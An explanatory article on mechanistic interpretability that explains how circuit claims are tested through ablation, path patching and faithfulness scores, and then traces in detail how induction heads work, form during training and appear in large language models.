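# Three small circuits found in neural networks: induction heads, Fourier modular addition and greater-than

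## What a circuit is and how a claim about one is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in terms of the network's own parts. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training data, and a training procedure then adjusts the weights (the numbers that determine what the network does) until the outputs are good. Because nobody writes the steps the network uses to compute its outputs, researchers have to discover them after training, and the steps behind most of what a large language model does are still unknown.

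Researchers have described only a few neural network behaviours almost step by step. Three examples are how language models continue a passage that has already appeared once in the text, how small networks add numbers modulo a fixed number (the way a clock face adds hours), and how GPT-2 small picks an end year later than the start year when a sentence gives the dates of a war. GPT-2 small is the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and much of this research uses it because its size makes it easier to analyse. In each case, researchers attribute the behaviour to a circuit, which is a subset of the network's parts and of the connections between them.

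### One sentence through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, and so are the networks in which people first worked out these three mechanisms. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses the example of the unfinished sentence "The keys on the cabinet". A good next word is "are", but a model that used only the last word would tend to get this wrong, because "cabinet" is singular.

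The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each of the five words here is one token. The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Every position in the sentence then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each later part of the network reads from that vector, computes something and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever one part writes there stays available to every later part unless something subtracts it.

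Attention heads move information between positions. At the position of "cabinet", a head multiplies the current vector by one matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vectors at "cabinet" and every earlier position by a second matrix to get keys. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The head multiplies the same vectors by a third matrix to get values. It averages the values using the attention weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at "cabinet". So a head that puts a weight of 0.9 on "keys" mostly copies information about "keys", perhaps that it is plural. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, while the values and output matrix determine what it copies from them, so researchers can study the two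 separately.

An MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, is a layer of neurons that works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP at "cabinet" has no access to the vector at "keys", but if a head has already copied the information "plural subject" to "cabinet", the MLP can use it to make "are", "were" and "have" more likely as the next word.

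After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector at "cabinet" into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, and a gap of 2 between the logits of "are" and "is" makes "are" about 7.4 times as likely (e² ≈ 7.4). The final vector is a plain sum:

final vector = token's starting vector + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLPs

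Apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation, each logit is therefore also a sum, so a researcher can calculate how much any single part contributed directly to the logit for "are". GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, so there are 144 heads and 12 MLPs to check.

### The circuit as a subgraph

These parts form a graph. The nodes are the heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from one node to another when the first node's output is part of the second's input. Each part's input is a running sum of everything before it, so nearly every part connects to every later one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subgraph that leads from the input tokens to the logits. Researchers can also draw a finer graph, with single neurons or directions in the activations as nodes.

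A circuit is always for some behaviour, which must be defined too. In practice, the behaviour is defined by a set of prompts and a score, such as the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, stress that the choice of prompts is part of the claim. The same head may do something quite different on other text, so evidence from a narrow set of sentences only supports an explanation of what the head does on similar sentences.

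### Tests, from weaker to stronger

Looking is the cheapest test. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They noticed heads in the late layers that put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. They then took the vectors at name tokens and multiplied them by the matrices that determine what these heads write. For each of the three main heads, the same name came out among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence that the heads can copy names. It is weaker evidence that the model's answer depends on them, because some other part might do the same job or cancel their output. (In a network small enough to multiply out completely, reading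 the weights can come much closer to proof.)

Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a particular part of the network. The researcher removes or replaces the part's output and checks whether the behaviour suffers. The crudest version sets the output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts may rely on the ablated part's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Mean ablation substitutes the part's average output over a set of inputs, which removes whatever varies across that set and leaves whatever stays the same. A third option substitutes the part's output from a run on one other input, usually a "corrupted" prompt that differs from the "clean" one in a single respect. For the cabinet sentence, the corrupted prompt is "The key on the cabinet". Swapping in a head's output from that run removes the information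 that the subject is plural and keeps the information that a verb should come next.

So what the experiment tests depends partly on the replacement value. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that faithfulness scores also change with this value.

Ablating one part at a time can understate or overstate a part's own contribution. When Wang and colleagues ablated all their name-copying heads at once, the gap between the logits of the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally copy the name did so instead. A small effect therefore does not prove that a part was unused. A large effect may be indirect, since ablating a head changes the input to everything after it.

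Path patching deals with the indirect effects. Suppose a head in layer 5 feeds both the MLP in layer 8 and the logits, and a researcher wants to know whether the head matters through that MLP. She runs the corrupted sentence and stores the head's output. Then she runs the clean sentence, replacing the head's clean output with the stored one only in the input to the layer-8 MLP. The MLP and everything that depends on it then run as usual. If the model's prediction shifts towards "is", the route from the head to the MLP carried the number of the subject. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to any set of routes through a network. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) used it to trace how a start year affects the end year.

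After mapping single routes, a researcher can test the whole proposed circuit. In the sufficiency test, the circuit's edges carry signals from the clean sentence, and every other edge in the network carries signals from the corrupted one. The test is demanding when the circuit is small, because nearly all the edges then carry corrupted signals. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov aimed for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1 to 2% of its edges, or roughly 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small.

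The necessity test reverses the arrangement, so that only the circuit gets the corrupted input. It can show that a circuit is incomplete when the sufficiency test cannot. Suppose a network contains two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the answer. If a researcher has found only one of them, it will still pass the sufficiency test perfectly. But if the researcher corrupts only that mechanism's input, the network will still answer correctly, so the researcher must have missed something.

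Wang and colleagues went further with a criterion they call completeness, which requires the circuit alone and the full network to perform about equally well after any subset of the circuit's heads is removed from both. Their circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of the full network's performance. It looked complete when they removed heads at random or by type, but when they searched for the worst subsets, they found some for which the circuit and network differed by as much as 3.09 logits, compared with an original gap of 3.56 between the two names. They reported that the circuit failed this hardest test, a result that fairly represents the field's better work. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) remark that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once.

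### A faithfulness score, worked through

Faithfulness is the share of the full network's behaviour that remains when only the circuit gets the real input. In an invented example, the behaviour is measured as the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs, averaged over many sentences like the one about the keys.

| Run | Circuit's edges carry | All other edges carry | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
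| Full network, clean input | "keys" | "keys" | 0.60 |
| Full network, corrupted input | "key" | "key" | −0.50 |
| Sufficiency test | "keys" | "key" | 0.38 |
| Necessity test | "key" | "keys" | −0.39 |

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov measure how far the circuit brings the network back from the corrupted score to the clean one. If *b* is the clean score, *b′* the corrupted score and *m* the score in the sufficiency test, then

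faithfulness = (*m* − *b′*) / (*b* − *b′*) = (0.38 + 0.50) / (0.60 + 0.50) = 0.88 / 1.10 = 80%

The same formula applied to the necessity test gives 0.11 / 1.10 = 10%, so the parts outside the circuit can do about a tenth of the job without it. Some researchers instead divide the circuit's score by the full network's, which would give 0.38 / 0.60, or 63%, for the same experiment. The two calculations agree only when the corrupted score is zero or the circuit is perfect, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows which calculation produced it.

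Averaging can also let errors on different prompts cancel out. If the full network scores 0.60 on each of two prompts, while the circuit scores 0.90 on one and 0.30 on the other, the circuit's average is also 0.60 and its faithfulness is 100%, although it matches the network on neither prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this by taking the size of the discrepancy on each prompt before averaging. The average discrepancy here is 0.30. If the corrupted score is again −0.50 on both prompts, the proportion explained on their scale is 1 − 0.30/1.10, or 73%.

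A circuit's faithfulness score, however high, also means little unless it is well above the score of randomly chosen edges. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison in its search for the circuits that handle the difference between living and non-living things. At the size where the real circuits first reached 85% faithfulness, they scored 86 to 94 points higher than the random ones, in GPT-2 and in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters.

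Even an excellent score on the sufficiency test shows only that these heads and MLPs are enough to produce the behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that finding which parts matter for a behaviour is a different task from finding what those parts compute. The test cannot distinguish between two explanations of what the heads and MLPs do with the numbers, so evidence for either explanation has to come from the weights, the activations and more specific interventions.

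### What it means for a circuit to hold up

When people say that a circuit finding "held up", they can mean at least four different things. The minimum is that it passed a causal test, in which somebody intervened on the circuit and the behaviour changed as the explanation predicted. Such a test covers one network and one set of prompts.

They may mean that the circuit was found again, ideally by different people using a different method. Repeating one's own search is a weaker check. *Where Animacy Lives* repeated its search with three different samples of prompts, and the resulting circuits shared between 80 and 100% of their combined edges. Such agreement still needs a causal test, because Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov found that a circuit can overlap heavily with a known one and still be less faithful to the model.

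Researchers may also claim that the mechanism appears in other networks, such as the same architecture trained again from a different random start, a bigger model, or a model from another company. Seeing the same behaviour in those networks is not enough to show this, since a different mechanism could produce it.

The last meaning is that no better account has replaced the original one. Even if the parts are the right ones, the interventions work and other teams confirm them, the description of what the parts compute may still turn out to be wrong or too simple.

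A circuit could meet all four standards and still be unusual, one of the few parts of a network simple enough for people to describe. Why could researchers find these three mechanisms when so much else in the same kind of network is hard to describe? How much of each mechanism remains in models far larger than those in which it was first found? Does most of what a network does depend on so few parts that are this easy to understand, or are these three circuits exceptions?

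## Induction heads in small transformers

A language model that has read "Mrs Dursley" twice on a page gives "Dursley" a high probability when "Mrs" comes up again, even if the name was rare in its training data. In small transformers, this prediction comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. They usually depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which writes each token's predecessor into that token's position.

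Elhage and colleagues found this pair of heads in a transformer with two layers of attention and no MLPs. Leaving out the MLPs removes about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. But almost every remaining step is a matrix multiplication, so they could multiply the weights together and see what a head does to tokens without running the network.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

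An attention head's query and key matrices multiply into a single matrix that determines which tokens the head attends to. Its value and output matrices multiply into another, which determines what the head copies from those tokens. Elhage and colleagues call these products the query-key circuit and the output-value circuit. Each is much smaller than the mechanism behind a whole behaviour, which is also called a circuit.

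In a one-layer model, a researcher can write out an attention head's query-key and output-value circuits as tables of tokens. The query-key table gives a score for each pair of a current token and an earlier token. The output-value table gives how much attending to each token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. The tables fully describe the algorithm, but they are far too large for anyone to keep in mind.

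What an attention head writes depends on the token it attends to, not on the token it attends from, and this can cause errors. Suppose a head attends from "in" back to "keep" and makes "mind" more likely, and also attends from "at" back to "keep" and makes "bay" more likely. It must then also make "bay" more likely after "in" and "mind" more likely after "at". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in their one-layer models.

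In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's own logit. A few came close to induction. A tokenizer may store "Ralph" as one token when a space comes before it, but split it into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" token and raise the logit of "alph". This works only because the model stored the link between those tokens in its weights during training.

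### Why one layer cannot do it

If the pattern repeats, the token after "A B C D A" is B, and the token after "A D C B A" is D. A first-layer head computes the score between the final A and an earlier B from those two tokens and perhaps their positions. It has no information about the token before B, because the vector at B's position starts out containing only B. Based on content alone, B therefore gets the same score whether it follows A or C. A head could learn to attend a fixed distance back, but that would help only with repeats at that distance.

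(There is a theoretical way out. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, cite a result by Clayton Sanford and colleagues that a single layer can manage if the model's vectors are exponentially larger.)

A second-layer head reads a stream to which the first layer has already added something. Those additions can change its queries, its keys or its values, and Elhage and colleagues call the three cases Q-, K- and V-composition. The basic induction head uses K-composition. Write *e*(*j*) for the starting vector of the token at position *j*, and *P* for the output-value matrix of the previous-token head. If that head puts all its attention one position back, then after the first layer the stream at position *j* is

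*x*(*j*) = *e*(*j*) + *P* *e*(*j* − 1)

Now let *M* be the query-key matrix of the induction head. Its score between the current position *i* and an earlier position *j* is *x*(*i*)ᵀ *M* *x*(*j*), which multiplies out into four terms. The one that does the work is

*e*(*i*)ᵀ *M* *P* *e*(*j* − 1)

This term compares the current token with the token before position *j*. If the combined matrix *MP* gives a high score to identical tokens and a low score to different ones, the head attends to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. The term that compares the current token with the token at *j*, *e*(*i*)ᵀ *M* *e*(*j*), should stay small, because the identity of B doesn't help the head find B. The two terms can stay separate because the previous-token head can write in directions of the stream that the token's own vector barely uses. The identity of B matters only afterwards,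 when the output-value matrix copies it.

### A B C D A B, token by token

Suppose the induction head gives a position a score of 8 if the token before it matches the current token, and 0 if it doesn't. Elhage and colleagues put a special marker at the start of each text, and their induction heads attended to it when there was no match. Suppose also that this marker always scores 4, and that the head writes almost nothing when it attends there.

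| Position | Token | What the previous-token head writes there | Where the induction head mostly attends | Next token it raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | "follows the start marker" | start marker | none |
| 2 | B | "follows A" | start marker | none |
| 3 | C | "follows B" | start marker | none |
| 4 | D | "follows C" | start marker | none |
| 5 | A | "follows D" | position 2 | B |
| 6 | B | "follows A" | position 3 | C |

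At position 5, the query matches the label "follows A". Position 2 has that label, so it scores 8. Softmax gives it a weight of e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁴ + 4), or about 98%, and the output-value matrix copies B. At position 6, the current token is B, so the head attends to position 3 and raises the logit for C. At the first four positions, nothing matches, and the start marker gets between 93% and 98% of the attention.

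If the text continues with C D A, the label "follows A" will be at positions 2 and 6. Both hold B, so the head makes B more likely again. If B had followed A once and C had followed A once, the head would attend equally to both positions and make both tokens more likely. The head's output therefore roughly reflects how often each token has followed A so far.

### How well the weights fit the story

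Elhage and colleagues first measured how much each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head, by multiplying the relevant matrices and comparing the size of the product with what random matrices would give. In the two-layer model they took apart, the only substantial connection was K-composition between one first-layer head and several in the second layer. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and a little to the current token and the one two back. (A software bug introduced an error into the published diagram of these measurements, and they later supplied a corrected one.)

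Next they ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. These heads attended where the theory predicts, even though such text looks nothing like the training data.

The most direct check used eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor, which is negative if the vector flips. If an output-value table has mostly positive eigenvalues, groups of tokens tend to raise their own logits, which is roughly what copying means. If the matching term in the query-key circuit has mostly positive eigenvalues, tokens tend to match themselves. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but all the induction heads in this model were extremely positive on both measures.

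Elhage and colleagues had picked out the heads for their strong K-composition, but that doesn't make the eigenvalue evidence quite circular, because heads with strong K-composition could also have had negative eigenvalues and avoided matches. The evidence isn't a proof either, because, as they point out, a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some of the tokens it is supposed to copy. It seems strong for this one model, because the weights, the attention patterns and the behaviour on strange input all agree. It is weaker for models with MLPs, because nobody can multiply everything out in the same way.

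### A definition by behaviour

To look for induction heads in bigger models, researchers needed a definition that did not depend on reading weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two properties, both measured on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Prefix matching means the head attends to tokens that came after earlier copies of the current token (or of the last few tokens). Copying means the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

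The usual score for prefix matching is an average attention weight. Aoyama and colleagues, for example, draw 50 random tokens and repeat them. For each token in the second copy, they record the head's attention weight on the token just after its first occurrence, 49 positions back. A head that always puts all its attention there scores 1.

In ordinary text, a model could predict "Francisco" after "San" without looking back at earlier tokens. It could also use a simpler copying head, of the kind found in one-layer models, which attends to any earlier token that would plausibly come next. So a head might appear to do induction on a page about San Francisco while relying on word pairs stored in its weights during training. In a repeated sequence of random tokens, almost all the pairs are new and no token is a more plausible successor than another, so the first copy of the sequence is the only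 useful information about what comes next in the second.

The definition covers only behaviour, so heads that work differently can meet it. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second method in GPT-2, a model that adds a vector for each position to the residual stream. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies its position, say 1. The induction head then shifts this position by one in its query and attends to position 2. This is Q-composition, since the earlier head changes the query instead of the key. The models that Elhage and colleagues analysed could not do this, because they kept position information out of the residual stream.

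### The abrupt change during training

A new network has no induction heads. Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers through training to see when they form. They also measured in-context learning, the improvement in prediction that comes from earlier material in the prompt without any change of weights. Their measure was how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. (The loss at a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, in units called nats.)

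Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token of a text grew abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats. After this change, the geometric mean probability of the correct token was about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply over the same period, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

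Olsson and colleagues compared the model's predictions before and after the change on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. As one would expect, the model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, and worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", which comes after two occurrences of "Mrs Dursley".

The timing of the change is approximate. For the larger models, Olsson and colleagues saved a snapshot only each time the number of training steps doubled, so they could place the change to within about a factor of two. The small models have much finer records, and their change probably came somewhat earlier (Aoyama and colleagues give the range in Olsson and colleagues' work as 1 to 3 billion tokens). That range overlaps with the first 1.5 billion tokens, when the learning rate was still rising. Each model was also trained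 only once, and all models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order. Changes that happen at the same time could therefore have causes other than induction heads.

An experiment with a changed architecture makes this less likely. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the key at a position with the key one position back:

new key at *j* = *s* × (key at *j*) + (1 − *s*) × (key at *j* − 1)

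Each head learns its own value of *s*, between 0 and 1. When *s* is close to 0, the key at B comes from the A before it, which the previous-token head normally supplies. If one-layer models are limited because they lack such keys, the modified ones should improve, and two-layer models should no longer need to develop a previous-token head first.

One-layer models with these "smeared" keys developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before. The training schedule and data were unchanged, so neither can explain the shift. The experiment doesn't show whether larger models rely on the same mechanism, so the hypothesis that induction heads do most of the in-context learning in those models needs separate evidence.

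### Why the parts arrive together

It seems odd at first that gradient descent finds this mechanism. Gradient descent makes small changes that each reduce the loss a little, but a previous-token head doesn't help with induction until a later head reads its output, and the later head has nothing to read until the previous-token head forms. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked out how training overcomes this problem in a simplified case.

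Muşat and colleagues use a task that presents *N* pairs, each an item followed by its label, and then repeats one of the items. The model must produce the matching label. The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer. With vectors of size *D*, it has 28*D*² weights, or 114,688 when *D* is 64. They prove that training can move these weights in only 19 independent directions, whatever *D* is.

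Muşat and colleagues use an argument from symmetry. They assume that the weights start at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that rotating the item vectors, label vectors or position vectors leaves the distribution of data unchanged. The average gradient must then look the same after a rotation, and only very simple matrices have this property. Each block of each weight matrix therefore stays a multiple of the identity matrix, a multiple of one fixed matrix that links an item's position to its label's, or a mixture of the two. That leaves 3 free numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer. When they trained networks in the ordinary way, with random batches of data, the networks ended up with approximately the predicted structure.

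Only three of the 19 numbers grew large, and they are the parts of an induction head. One makes each label attend to the item just before it. Another makes the repeated item attend to the label that has picked up a matching item. The third sends the retrieved label to the output. When Muşat and colleagues held the other 16 at zero, the loss fell in nearly the same way and slightly sooner, so these three are sufficient in this setting. They credit Gautam Reddy with an earlier model of an induction head that has three corresponding parameters. Reddy wrote his parameters directly into the attention scores, and Muşat and colleagues add an account of how gradient descent arrives at them.

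The parts form in the opposite order from the one in which the network uses them:

- The output part comes first. Untrained attention still returns an average of everything in the context, and this average contains a little of the correct label. Passing it on reduces the loss slightly. The signal is proportional to 1/*N*, so this part takes time proportional to *N*.
- Once the output works, the matching part has something to gain. The untrained first layer also returns an average, so each label already holds a faint trace of its item, again of strength about 1/*N*. Two faint signals multiply, and this part takes time proportional to *N*².
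- With matching and output in place, the previous-token part gets a strong gradient and grows quickly.

The circular dependence between the parts was never complete, because averages supply a weak version of each missing part. This also helps explain why the change is abrupt, since the last part grows fast when the other two are already in place.

The total time grows as *N*², so twice as many pairs take about four times as long. To get this result, Muşat and colleagues also assume that only the three numbers can change, that all the input vectors are at right angles to each other, and that the repeated item always belongs to the last pair. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. The parts may well form in the same order in larger models, but I don't expect the exponent to be exactly 2.

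### Predicting when the heads form

Aoyama and colleagues approached the same question with real text. They trained small GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of English web pages, varying the batch size *B* (how many texts the model processes before each update of its weights) and the context size *C* (how many tokens each text contains). The number of training tokens at which induction heads appeared closely followed

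*N* = 574,000 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

*N* here is the number of training tokens, not pairs. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. With 512 texts per update, it gives about 407 million tokens, or 780 updates. Larger batches therefore make the heads form after fewer updates but more tokens.

Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Aoyama and colleagues trained models of up to 350 million parameters themselves and used Pythia, a family of models with public snapshots from early in training, for the rest.

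A correlation like that over such a wide range can still leave large errors in the prediction for a single training run. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about a million tokens per update, with a context of 8,192 tokens, so the batch size was about 128. The formula gives roughly 0.4 billion tokens for these values, well short of the 1 to 3 billion that Aoyama and colleagues quote for that work. The constant probably depends on factors the formula omits, perhaps including how the learning rate rises at the start of training.

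In web text, doubling the context size cuts the number of updates before induction heads form by about a third. This appears to conflict with Muşat and colleagues' finding that a longer context slows everything down. But longer text also gives the model more predictions to learn from at each update, and more repeated pairs of tokens. In the item-and-label task, only one prediction per sequence counts, so extra pairs only add distractors. Aoyama and colleagues make a similar point about another artificial recall task, in which longer contexts also delayed the heads.

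Whether induction heads form depends on repetition in the training data. Models trained on contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never developed them. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web pages and controlled its frequency, which is how often a token A reappears after an earlier A B, and its reliability, which is how often B then follows again. When frequency was 10%, heads formed at a reliability of 30% or more but not at 10% or 20%. When reliability was 10%, they did not form at any frequency. This makes sense because a head that copies B is useful only if B follows A again often enough.

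When the underlying process chose each token independently of the one before it, prefix-matching scores stayed low even when repeated pairs had 90% frequency and 90% reliability. However, other measures showed partial signs of induction in some of these models.

### Partial matches count too

In the worked example, the induction head put 98% of its attention on the exact match and 2% elsewhere. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) argues that trained heads do something useful that most theoretical work misses. That work assumes that the head attends only to exact matches, so that it simply counts what followed them.

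An n-gram is a run of *n* tokens. Before neural networks, language models predicted the next word by counting n-grams. Longer contexts are more specific than shorter ones but occur less often, which makes their counts less reliable. If "the old grey" appears only once in the training text, followed by "mare", an exact count puts the probability of "mare" at 100%. The standard remedy, smoothing, mixes in evidence from shorter contexts or adds a small constant to every count.

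D'Angelo and colleagues studied sequences drawn from an alphabet of five symbols, in which the next symbol depends on the previous two. Each sequence has its own table of probabilities, so a model can learn those probabilities only from the sequence itself. There are 25 possible two-symbol contexts, so each occurs only two or three times on average in a sequence of 64 symbols, and counting what followed its exact matches gives a poor estimate of the probabilities.

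They constructed a two-layer transformer for this task. Two heads in the first layer copy the symbols one and two places back. A second-layer head compares these with the current context and gives each earlier position a weight proportional to

e^(β₁ × [most recent symbol matches] + β₂ × [older symbol matches])

where each bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose both β values are 2, and the sequence so far contains one full match, six half matches and 20 positions with no match. Their weights are 54.6, 7.4 and 1 each. The full match gets 46% of the attention, the half matches share 37%, and the others share 17%. With both values at 5, the full match gets 96%, and as they grow further the head approaches pure counting. If there is no full match, the half matches take over without any separate rule.

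This closely resembles Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a classical method that averages predictions from contexts of different lengths. The classical method uses fixed weights, whereas here the weights depend on how many matches the sequence contains. The head can also use matches on the older symbol alone, which the classical method ignores.

A second kind of smoothing uses a start marker. In this construction, attention to the marker adds the same small amount to every symbol, as if each had occurred a few extra times. If a context has occurred twice, followed by the same symbol both times, adding one imaginary occurrence of each of the five symbols lowers that symbol's probability from 100% to 3/7, or about 43%.

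Trained models used whichever kind of smoothing suited the data. When the 25 contexts had unrelated probabilities, models without a start marker spread their attention over partial matches, and models with one used it to add constant counts. Both came close to the best possible prediction. When contexts with the same recent symbol had similar probabilities, the models used partial matches even when they had a start marker, and did better than any fixed addition to the counts. They also gave more weight to matches on the recent symbol than to matches on the older one. With only β₁ and β₂ trained, the construction did as well as fully trained networks on this second kind of data. An ordinary two-layer transformer, with an MLP and a normal residual stream, developed the same attention patterns.

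This correction doesn't change the wiring that Elhage and colleagues described, in which the first layer copies earlier tokens and the second matches against them. They had also noted that some two-layer models match on more than one preceding token. The correction changes the description of what the head computes to a weighted average over better and worse matches, with exact copying as the extreme case. D'Angelo and colleagues tested this on five symbols, not on language. The standard test with repeated random tokens would hardly show the difference, because random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 produce almost no partial matches.

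## Induction heads in large language models

The evidence that large language models contain induction heads is strong and fairly easy to collect. People often confuse this claim with a second one, that the heads do most of the models' in-context learning, including learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt. A model could contain dozens of induction heads, use them to repeat names and phrases, and still learn new tasks by some other means.

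### Finding the heads

The test with repeated random tokens also makes it easy to find candidate induction heads in large models. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ran it on two open models, Llama-3-8B (8 billion parameters, 1,024 attention heads) and InternLM2-20B (20 billion parameters, 2,304 heads). About 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B had a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more, and some scored as high as 0.98. Both models had high-scoring heads in many layers.

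Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found similar induction scores at every size. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, found induction heads again in the Pythia family. The heads also remain after instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, compared induction scores before and after this training in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The average score changed by at most 0.04 in each of the four, though the families differed a lot in where the high scores were.

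Newer models often organise attention differently from the models in which Elhage and colleagues first found induction heads. Each head in GPT-2 and Pythia has its own query, key and value matrices, whereas Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which groups of heads share keys and values. The heads in a group match their separate queries against the same keys, so if those keys contain the label "follows A", every head in the group can use it. Some heads have high prefix-matching scores under both designs. Crosbie and Shutova say it remains unclear whether induction heads form differently when heads share keys. They also note that they identified the heads by their behaviour and did not trace the mechanism.

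### The hypothesis about most in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. Literal copying can't do that much, so the hypothesis depends on a looser version of the mechanism. A head might find an earlier token similar to the current token A and predict something similar to what came next, instead of finding A itself and copying the token B that followed it. If A is an English word and the similar earlier token is its French equivalent, the same procedure gives word-by-word translation.

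A model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters has heads that appear to work like this. When the model reads a passage that repeats the same sentences in English, French and German, one head attends to the earlier-language version of the word that should come next. Its attention jumps around where the word order differs. Another head works on lines of two words and a label, where the label depends on the categories of the words. At the end of "January bird", it attends mainly to the label of "April fish", which is also a month and an animal, rather than the label of "grey bird", which shares a word with the query. On a range of such problems, about 65% of its attention went to correct positions. Both heads also pass the ordinary test with random tokens, with prefix-matching scores of 0.85 and 0.94.

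These are hand-picked examples, and Olsson and colleagues count them only as making the hypothesis plausible. They were unusually explicit about how much each kind of evidence supports. Their own overall grades were:

| Claim | Small models with attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
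| Induction heads do most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The causal evidence comes from ablations. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They did not ablate their full-scale models, partly because of the compute required. A larger model has more heads to remove and each run takes longer, so they estimate that the compute for a full set of ablations grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33. A model 1,000 times as large would need about 10,000 times as much compute to test.

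For large models, Olsson and colleagues relied mainly on timing. In-context learning improved abruptly while induction heads were forming and then stayed constant. They note that this is better evidence about what caused the abrupt improvement than about what produces in-context learning in the finished model, because another mechanism could gradually replace the heads later in training without changing the total amount of in-context learning.

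### Two measures with one name

That table covers only one measure of in-context learning, the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, which Yin and Steinhardt call the token-loss difference. Most other researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, where the prompt gives several examples of a task and the score is the model's accuracy on a new case. Olsson and colleagues described both meanings and chose the loss measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. They expected the two to correlate on average.

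"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" already contained a reason to doubt the token-loss difference as a measure of few-shot ability. After the abrupt change, the difference was about the same in models of very different sizes, whereas few-shot accuracy usually improves a great deal with size. The paper argues that an equal gain is harder for a bigger model, which already predicts the 50th token better. That may be right, but a measure that is the same for weak and strong models isn't a good guide to what more the strong ones can do.

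The measure can also rise when a model gets worse. Removing most of the other attention heads seemed to increase in-context learning in the small models. Olsson and colleagues suggest this happens because a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge of the language or the earlier text, so when the general knowledge is damaged, the earlier text improves predictions more.

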